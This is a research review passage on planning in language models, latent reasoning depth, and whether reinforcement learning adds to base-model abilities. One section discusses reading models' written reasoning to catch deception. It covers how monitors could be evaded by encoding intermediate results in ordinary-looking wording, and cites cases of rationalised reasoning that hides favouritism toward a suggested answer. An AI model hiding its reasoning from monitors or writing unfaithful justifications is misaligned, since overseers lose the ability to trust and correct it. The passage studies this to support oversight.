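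Dong and colleagues also tested the probes at successive points in an answer. For difficult medical questions, the probes predicted at the start whether the model would be right, became less accurate in the middle and improved again towards the end. They suggest that the model first outlines the answer, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall plan. However, they trained the probes on activations from the prompt and reused them at later positions, so the drop in accuracy may only show that the model represents the same information differently while it is writing.

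Experiments that change the model's answer are more informative. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. Later work found the same in newer models trained to reason. Maar and colleagues argue that the model must have been considering the suggested answer before it wrote the reasoning, which would make this both forward and backward planning.

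Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model could not do, and the model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate number that would produce it. This is clear evidence of backward planning, because the goal determined an earlier step. But the goal was in the prompt, so the model did not have to choose and store one. It could look back at the prompt, much as most open models look back at the word they have to rhyme with. These cases show that written reasoning can lead to a conclusion fixed in advance, but not that models usually reach their conclusions before they write.

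### How many steps fit before the first word

How far ahead a model plans is a poor guide to how much it can compute without writing out intermediate steps. Choosing "night" to rhyme with "fright" takes little computation, even if many words come before it. Predicting the next token can also require a long series of calculations.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this second quantity, which they call latent planning depth. They used the same path-finding task as Bachmann and Nagarajan, but had the model write only the first node of the correct path, so it could not learn to fill in the rest by copying.

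In the earlier example, 7 → 2 → 9 → 4, working back from the goal to the start takes three steps, so the depth is three. Each additional node on the path adds a step. The paths all look alike from the start, so no shortcut does better than guessing.

Guessing is easier with fewer paths, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for the number of paths, k:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two paths and 0.67 with ten. The graphs had two, three, four, five or ten paths. A model counted as reaching a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of these numbers of paths, so it may not have solved every graph of that depth.

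The researchers trained a separate copy of each model at each depth, except for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune. They instead gave GPT-5.4 worked examples in the prompt and turned off its hidden reasoning.

| Model | Greatest depth reached | Numbers of paths with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 5 of 5 |
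| Qwen 3 8B | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4, not fine-tuned | 7 | At least 1 of 5 |

The small transformer's success at depth three qualifies Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that next-token training fails completely on these graphs, since they had not tested such short paths. But the depth limit rises slowly with model size. GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer and gained only two steps. The ability to handle many paths at once improved most with size.

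The fine-tuned models mostly either solved a type of graph almost perfectly or stayed at chance. During training, the small transformer first learned to name any node next to the start. Its accuracy then usually jumped to nearly 100% on graphs of depth three, but it never rose above guessing at depth four, where the model memorised the training graphs instead. Giving it up to 32 layers, more attention heads or wider activations did not help.

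The main difficulty is finding the method, because partial progress isn't rewarded in training. Models trained on paths of five steps could follow paths of up to eight, although models learned nothing when trained directly on six, seven or eight steps. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more paths, its attention concentrated on the correct path, working back from the goal layer by layer.

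There is also a limit to how far a model can trace a path back from its goal. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on longer paths than it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct path but beyond the first, because it had stopped tracing back too soon.

Models trained to write down the steps of the path did not have this problem at the depths tested. After only 20 training updates, they solved graphs that required 20 steps.

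These results come from one artificial task, and some of the tests were small. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100 graphs at a time and tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 100 graphs. GPT-5.4 might have looked further ahead with fine-tuning, and the version they used dates from March 2026, so later models may have a higher limit. Real problems also tend to offer partial clues that these graphs are designed to exclude. A model might learn to work through more steps without writing them down if each step brought some reward.

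### What this means for people who read a model's reasoning

Some developers and safety researchers monitor models by reading their written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful intentions. This works only if a model has to write down the steps that matter. Xu and colleagues argue that their results support the practice, because a model that can work through only a few dependent steps internally will have to write out a complicated plan. They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without written reasoning.

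The limit on how many steps a model can carry out without writing them down offers protection, but that limit depends on how developers train the model. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers carried out at least 15 steps this way almost perfectly. Their training included short paths as well as long ones, so they could extend a method they had already learned. Xu and colleagues also trained their own small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the written steps. On graphs with two paths, it reached a depth of six, twice the depth it had reached without this training. A developer who rewards shorter reasoning to save money might therefore raise the limit unintentionally.

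The limit also applies to a single pass through the model, before it writes a token. A long answer takes many passes, and each can use the words already written. If ordinary-looking wording carried intermediate results from one pass to the next, the model could complete a longer calculation without writing anything a reader would recognise as a plan.

Many decisions that concern overseers need very few steps, such as favouring the answer a user has suggested. Studies of biased answers show that a model's written reasoning can hide this favouritism. Overseers can therefore trust written reasoning more when a task needs a long series of dependent steps than when the model is making a simple choice.

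For simple choices, probes might provide a useful second check. Dong and colleagues propose using them to detect a likely error early and interrupt the answer. Whether a probe proves that the model is planning matters less here, because a warning only has to predict what the model will do. The probe would still have to work on models and situations unlike those it was trained on. Dong and colleagues tested theirs on a different set of questions from the same kind of task, which is only a first step.

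## Whether planning comes from pre-training or from later training

The clearest case of a model building a line around a chosen word comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but because that model had been post-trained, the "rabbit" result can't show which stage of training taught it to plan. Open models are more useful for this question, because developers often release the base model alongside the tuned one. The studies that intervened on models' activations used different versions:

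| Study | Models | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Post-trained |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Post-trained |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Post-trained, with base versions in two grammar tests |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | 11 pairs of base and tuned versions, plus a tuned Qwen3 32B |
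| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Not stated |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Base |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Both |

Ma and Rui identify their models only by family and size. At least one of them, Qwen3 32B, must have been post-trained, because its developers released no base version.

Base models show some of the effects that researchers take as signs of planning. In every base model that Maar and colleagues tested, the wording of the second line favoured the right rhyme more often than chance, even after they removed the first line. Steering at the newline also worked in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so a model doesn't need post-training to use rhyme information stored there. It is still unclear whether later training adds to these effects.

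### Base and tuned versions of the same model

In Maar and colleagues' tests, the tuned models generally rhymed more consistently than their base versions, and steering generally changed their predictions at more points in the second line. Tuning improved rhyming enough to outweigh big differences in size. The tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, and slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B. Tokenization can't explain the gain from tuning, since both versions of a model split words the same way.

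Hanna and Ameisen found a more mixed pattern when they repeated their grammar tests on base Qwen-3 models. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models were slightly more likely than the tuned models to write "an" where it was needed. In the subtraction test, only the tuned models reliably wrote "is" when the answer was 1. The base models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, so they could do the subtraction.

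Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, because sentences that need "an" resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics. If they are right, pre-training is enough to teach a model to prepare for a noun, and later training can teach it to prepare for a number it can already calculate. But they compared only the base models' output, not the internal features that produced it, and their comparison did not include couplets.

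Nainani and colleagues looked inside the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B as they wrote code. They had classified the tuned model as planning on 13 exercises and improvising on 11. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 exercises, all six would be on planning exercises only about 1% of the time. But the planning exercises may be harder. The researchers had also chosen only exercises that the tuned model could solve, so the comparison could not reveal any that only the base model could solve.

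Two of the failures suggest that the base model was planning, but badly. In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. Another exercise asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The tuned model prepared to sort the digits, while the base model prepared to use Python's "max" function and never sorted them. When the researchers suppressed the tuned model's plan, it gave the same wrong answer as the base model.

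Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The minus-sign result supports this, because removing one early representation was enough to bring out a correct solution that the base model could already write. But the evidence comes from two exercises in one small model, and the test for planning was loose.

### Better planning, or just more rhyming?

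Tuned models may score higher on the rhyme measures simply because they follow instructions more often. All the couplets in Maar and colleagues' study began with "A rhyming couplet:". The tuned Gemma2 9B often offered to write another after its couplet, so it was treating these words as a request. A base model uses them only as evidence of what kind of text is likely to come next.

This matters because the measure of successful steering combines two quantities:

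share of lines with the target rhyme = share of lines that rhyme at all × share of those that steering redirects

Suppose a base model rhymes 40% of the time and its tuned version 80%, and steering redirects 90% of the rhymes in both. The base model would score 36% and the tuned model 72%, even though steering controls the rhyme equally well in both. The regeneration test has the same weakness, because a line that was never going to rhyme will seldom lead up to the right sound.

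The published results fit this explanation fairly well, because steering redirected most rhymes in nearly all the models, both base and tuned. The clearest exceptions were the base versions of two small models, Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Maar and colleagues also found that all their measures of planning rise with rhyming ability. When they kept only the cases in which models rhymed reliably, the measures were less closely correlated. An earlier effect of steering on the line was not associated with better rhyming, and some models wrote the rhyming word before the line could end naturally. The researchers used this filter to compare the measures with one another. Applying it to the pairs of base and tuned models would test more fairly whether tuning makes models prepare earlier, and would require no further training.

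Some evidence is harder to explain by more frequent rhyming. When a question had two plausible answers, steering towards one of them affected the tuned models more than the base models, but there was no clear pattern when the question strongly suggested a single answer. In the subtraction test, which also doesn't involve rhyme, the tuned models were clearly better at matching an early word to a later one.

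### Why training on its own words might push a model to plan

Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture about reinforcement learning concerns what happens when a model fails to prepare for a word it will write later. Suppose it is going to write "accountant" but writes "a" first. Teacher forcing would have supplied the correct "an", but when the model trains on its own output, the "a" stays in the text. The model must then write "a accountant" or switch to another noun, such as "bookkeeper". If the result earns less reward, the update makes "a" less likely next time. An early representation of "accountant" that promotes "an" would avoid the problem.

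This argument applies only when the damage lowers the reward and is hard to repair. A program that checks the final number in a mathematics answer gives the same reward to "there are 1 dog" as to "there is 1 dog". In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, even the best models usually abandoned the expected noun when given the wrong article. A model that can switch nouns, or find another rhyme, loses little by not planning. The pressure to plan should be stronger where an early choice rules out a correct ending, as when a program the model is writing begins with the wrong formula.

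Hanna and Ameisen offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it. The post-trained Qwen-3 models they studied still rarely planned more than a few tokens ahead, so later training had not made longer plans common in them.

### Answers that follow the same outline

A model can also respond to this kind of pressure by making its own writing more predictable. If many different words could follow at each step, the model can't rely on reaching a particular later point. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models tuned on human feedback solve this problem by returning to familiar passages, or "anchor spans," that serve as an outline for the answer.

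The researchers gave 80 short prompts to base and tuned models, including versions of Llama 2, and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model. Tuned models usually vary their wording less, so they restricted the base models to a narrower range of probable tokens, which made the overall variety of short phrases similar across base and tuned models.

The tuned answers still shared much longer passages. On average, the most common run of ten consecutive words or word pieces appeared in 60% of the tuned answers to a prompt, nearly twice the share for base answers. About a quarter of the tuned answers shared a run of 25, roughly the length of a sentence.

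Li and colleagues then lined up the answers with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The tuned model's answers overlapped more than the base model's throughout, and most of all at the beginning and end. They called a passage an anchor span if it was at least 30 characters long and occurred at the same point in at least 20% of the aligned answers. When they asked a tuned model for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its answers contained several of these spans in the same order, with varied wording in between. They found no such structure in the base model's answers.

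This resembles a writer working from an outline, but it doesn't show that the model represents a later passage before reaching it. The same passages could recur without any plan if each word were likely given the prompt and the words before it. A causal test would suppress an early representation of an anchor span, then check whether the span disappears and the words leading up to it change. Li and colleagues did not intervene on activations.

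Li and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. The probes predicted the tuned model's own text more accurately than the base model's. They acknowledge that this may be because tuned models write more predictable text. When the tuned models continued their own writing, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

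### Which stage narrows the answers

Li and colleagues compared base models with fully tuned ones, so they could not separate reinforcement learning from the stages before it. A later study did this for the variety of models' answers, though not for anchor spans. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of choices a model has for each token, which they call the branching factor:

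branching factor = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's answer and N is the number of tokens in it. A model choosing evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. Post-training usually reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2, leaving almost no choice of token.

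Yang and colleagues tested one openly released set of models on story writing after successive stages of training. Instruction tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Reinforcement learning then reduced it only to 2.17, as did DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Instruction tuning also had the larger effect in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released intermediate checkpoints, reducing the branching factor by 42.3%, compared with 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning.

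In the first set of models, about 90% of the narrowing happened during instruction tuning, which uses teacher forcing, before reinforcement learning on the model's own output. Repeated DPO, which collects new preferences on the model's latest answers, preserved more variety than ordinary DPO. If anchor spans arise from this general narrowing, they are weak evidence that training on a model's own words teaches it to plan.

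The base model also seems able to produce much of the narrow text. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B write answers, but a small tuned model supplied a word whenever the larger model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor fell soon afterwards. A few words typical of a tuned model's style were enough to make the rest of the base model's answer more predictable.

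Models tend to become more certain as they continue from their own text, even when there is nothing meaningful to plan, so growing certainty within an answer doesn't show that the model is following a plan. The branching factor usually declined as an answer went on, but it also declined when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing the text so far with random tokens made the branching factor jump and then fall again, in both base and tuned models.

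### The missing experiment

To find out whether reinforcement learning increases planning, researchers would need to run the same causal tests on one model after pre-training, after instruction tuning and at several points during reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have done this. Maar and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of each model, and Yang and colleagues followed models through the stages but didn't test for planning. Yang and colleagues point out that most developers release no intermediate checkpoints, and that many mix the stages together. The set of models they followed could be a starting point, because it includes checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

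At each checkpoint, researchers could patch the activations at an early position and measure whether the later word changes and whether the words before it change to fit. Patching is better than steering here because it doesn't require choosing a steering strength, which might suit one checkpoint better than another. The tests should include the choice of "an" before "accountant" and short programs as well as couplets, since many open models show little long-range planning in verse at any stage. Researchers should compare only prompts that every checkpoint completes correctly, so that they don't mistake better rhyming for better planning.

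Even a clear increase in planning during reinforcement learning would not show that the model had learned from its own bad plans, because it would also have seen more good answers. To control for this, researchers could train one copy of the instruction-tuned model with reinforcement learning and a second copy with teacher forcing on the first copy's successful answers. If Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture is right, the first copy will prepare for later words more often, because only that copy has had to continue from its own mistakes. If both copies follow requests more reliably but prepare no earlier than before, they have improved at following requests rather than at planning. If both prepare earlier to the same extent, good examples alone are enough to teach planning.

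## The case that reinforcement learning amplifies what the base model can already do

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models better at mathematics and programming, whether or not it makes them plan more. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for a strong version of the amplification view, in which every line of reasoning a trained model uses already exists in its base model. If they are right, a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly every problem that its trained version solves.

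### Why an answer that never appears earns no reward

The argument starts from the way RL updates a model. If r(y) is the reward, 1 or 0, for an answer y to a problem x, the change in the parameters that most increases the average reward is

Σ p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log p(y | x) (summing over every possible answer y)

Each correct answer influences the update in proportion to its current probability, so one that the model would write once in a million attempts has almost no effect.

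Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so training estimates the sum from a few samples. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of G answers, often eight. In simplified form, the update is

(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log p(yᵢ | x), where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage A is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so the optimiser makes the correct answer more probable. A group with no correct answer produces no update. An answer that was not sampled in the group has no term in the sum, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers.

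Progress on a problem therefore depends on how often a correct answer turns up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

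If the model samples eight answers each time it sees a problem, and each answer has a 0.01 probability of being correct, about one group in 13 will contain a correct answer. At a probability of 0.0001, about one group in 1,250 will, and most training runs use each problem far fewer times than that.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that this family of algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but a small enough probability has the same effect as zero.

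This may explain why RL on language models differs from RL on games. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero started without pre-training and kept discovering new strategies. Yue and colleagues point out that the space of possible texts is vastly larger than the space of moves in Go, so a language model finds rewards only because pre-training has already taught it to write sensible answers. Answers far from what it learned in pre-training are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so the search stays close to familiar solutions.

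### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Researchers test the amplification view with pass@k. Drawing exactly k answers per problem would give a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 0.5. The final score is the average over all problems.

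Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six problem sets ranged from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. Yue and colleagues also tested programming and math problems that included images. Their programming comparisons started from models that had already received some post-training, so those results isolate the effect of RL but don't describe pure base models.

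The RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Two RL-trained models with especially good AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but they also fell behind as k grew.

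The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821 from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
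| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose sharply, while success within 256 attempts slowly fell. But when Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO), three of them ended slightly above the base model's 69.1% success rate within 256 attempts on new problems. These results support the claim that RL adds little coverage better than the claim that it always removes some. Models trained with the six algorithms solved only 24 to 28% of the new problems on the first attempt, although the base model could solve 69% of them within 256.

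The trained models mostly solved problems that the models they started from had also solved. On the 30 AIME problems, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was no higher than on the most predictable of its own. This comparison covered only two problems, and averaging can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity by only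 about 1.4%.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every value of k tested. In distillation, the student trains on text it would rarely or never have written itself, so it isn't limited to learning from its own samples.

### Why hard problems stay unsolved

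An update of zero explains why RL fails to help with a problem, but not why a model would get worse at it. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by tracking results on individual problems. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems and sampled 256 answers to each problem before and after training.

Most of the improvement came on problems of medium difficulty. The smaller model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training problems it had originally solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved in one to four. Of the test problems in that hardest solvable group, 61% stayed in the same range after training and 17% dropped to no successes.

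Kim and colleagues attribute this to different problems sharing the same model parameters. A training batch might contain one hard problem and several easier ones. The model's answers to the hard problem will probably all be wrong, so only the easier problems shape the update, which can, as a side effect, make the hard problem's rare solution even rarer.

The reward itself doesn't favour this outcome. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) considers an ideal case in which training averages over every possible answer and penalises moving too far from the base model. Training would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. A factor of 100 would raise a probability of 0.01 to about 0.5. Real training uses small samples, so a rare solution may vanish before the model has been rewarded for it often enough to reinforce it.

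Zhou tested this account by changing GRPO. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight answers from the base model. If none is correct, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of rewarding its new answers. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and success with many attempts over ordinary GRPO. RL therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, although the method only protects solutions that the base model already had.

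Kim and colleagues also found that distillation, like RL, can raise accuracy without expanding what a model can solve. They trained a model on a stronger model's solutions, using only problems the weaker model could already sometimes solve. Its accuracy rose, but its coverage did not meaningfully increase. They conclude that distillation widens a model's abilities when it adds new knowledge, and that better reasoning habits alone are not enough.

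One of their results fits the amplification view less well. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RL-trained model's correct answers raised its accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's own 74.8%. Kim and colleagues infer that RL produced answers of a quality absent from the base model's output. But they used at most eight correct answers per problem, so the base model may also produce such answers, only rarely. Even so, RL did more than make the base model's typical correct answers more frequent.

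### Experiments with known pre-training data

Most of these studies use Qwen models, whose developers do not publish the pre-training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) instead pre-trained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data included three collections of worked solutions in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use code, in different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language.

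The researchers then applied RL with GSM8K problems. Within one pass through those problems, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched to writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM format. Its single-attempt accuracy rose fastest during that pass, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for departing from the base model preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

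RL usually amplified the pre-training format that had worked best for the base model, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the new model started with a similar mix, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. It ended up less accurate than the first model.

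A change of format explains only part of the improvement from RL. Training with RL on GSM8K alone raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, from 33.4% to 43.8%. The model had seen similar problems in pre-training, so it may have been making better use of what it had already learned. But Zhao and colleagues also found higher pass@64 on AIME problems after RL, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that RL never widens coverage.

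### Getting similar gains by sampling alone

If RL mainly makes a base model's better answers more frequent, another way of favouring those answers should bring similar gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without training the model or checking its answers. They sampled from a power distribution, in which the probability of a whole answer is proportional to

p(y | x)^α

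With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature, a common sampling setting, has a different effect because it sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a model can write three two-token answers: AB with probability 0.4, and BA and BB with probability 0.3 each. It starts with A 40% of the time. At the equivalent low temperature, the weights for starting with A and B are 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it starts with A only 16% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weights are 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, and it starts with A 61% of the time because A leads to the most probable answer. The choice of first token now depends on what can follow it. Karan and Du describe this as an implicit bias towards planning, though the looking ahead happens in the sampling procedure and not in the model's activations.

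Exact sampling would require the probability of every possible answer, so the method approximates it by rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then returns to a random earlier point and writes a new continuation. The method keeps or discards the new version according to how probable it is under the base model compared with the old one. It repeats this rewriting step ten times before moving to the next block.

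| Model | Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
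| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA, science | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from RL. Low temperature alone achieved two thirds of the gain, so comparing RL with the base model at its ordinary temperature overstates the effect of RL. The programming results are less informative because the RL training covered only mathematics.

Power sampling also avoided RL's loss of variety. With more than one attempt, it beat the RL-trained model on MATH500, and with many attempts it matched the base model. However, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. Later variants try to make it more efficient, including one in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) that uses the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling.

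These results show that a base model's own probabilities can identify many of the better answers without any reward. They don't show that RL works the same way, and a stronger RL run might have produced a wider gap.

### Lucky guesses and one-in-a-thousand abilities

The comparisons at large k count one correct answer among hundreds of attempts as a sign of ability. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Pass@k* that, as k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any problem with a chance of success above zero, even if the success comes from guesswork. One of their test sets, on probability, has only 30 different answers, so picking among them at random would give a 99% chance of being right at least once in 128 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems.

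Cover@τ, a proposed measure stricter than pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. At k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.01, so pass@k mostly reflects whether a model ever solves a problem.

RL looks much better under the stricter measure. On unfamiliar problems from five mathematical tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% in at least a fifth of its attempts before GRPO and 22.7% after. When the threshold was four fifths, it solved 1.1% before and 12.0% after. But supporters of the amplification view already accept that RL makes models more reliable, and the disagreement is over whether the base model's rare successes are real solutions.

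Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models reach many of their correct answers through incorrect reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the reasoning were correct, and had another language model judge the reasoning several times. Under ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the base Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

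Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. As long as correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, it earns a higher reward on average, and the updates make it more likely. But the trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the model showed no improvement on Minerva. The result also depends on their grading standard, which required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a short but valid solution from the base model might have failed.

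Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that a model could guess without reasoning, they found valid reasoning from the base model for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise found, by manual inspection of a random sample of outputs, that valid reasoning supported most correct answers.

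These checks cover too few problems to overturn the AIME results that Wen and colleagues report. Programming problems are better evidence because a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on them. But Wen and colleagues cite another model, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept its lead over its starting model on a recent programming benchmark.

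A model may produce a valid solution too rarely for it to count as a useful ability. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. The right threshold depends on the purpose. A programmer with automatic tests can use a model that writes one working program in a thousand, but someone who asks a medical question once can't rely on a model that is right that rarely. RL can reinforce a solution only if the model produces it often enough during training. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct solution more than 99% of the time.

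A model may also learn less from rare successes when training does use them. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, fine-tuned models on their own correct answers to logic questions they had failed on the first try. Training on questions that a model solved within a few more samples improved its later accuracy, while training on those that took a deeper search added no net gain. These were multiple-choice questions, so some of the later successes were probably guesses. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than RL, but it suggests that a success on the thousandth attempt is a different kind of evidence about what a model can do than a success on the fourth.

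### Tests on newer and larger models

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, extended the comparison to more models and far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some tasks. They counted how many problems each model gained or lost through RL, across mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and code:

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
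| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

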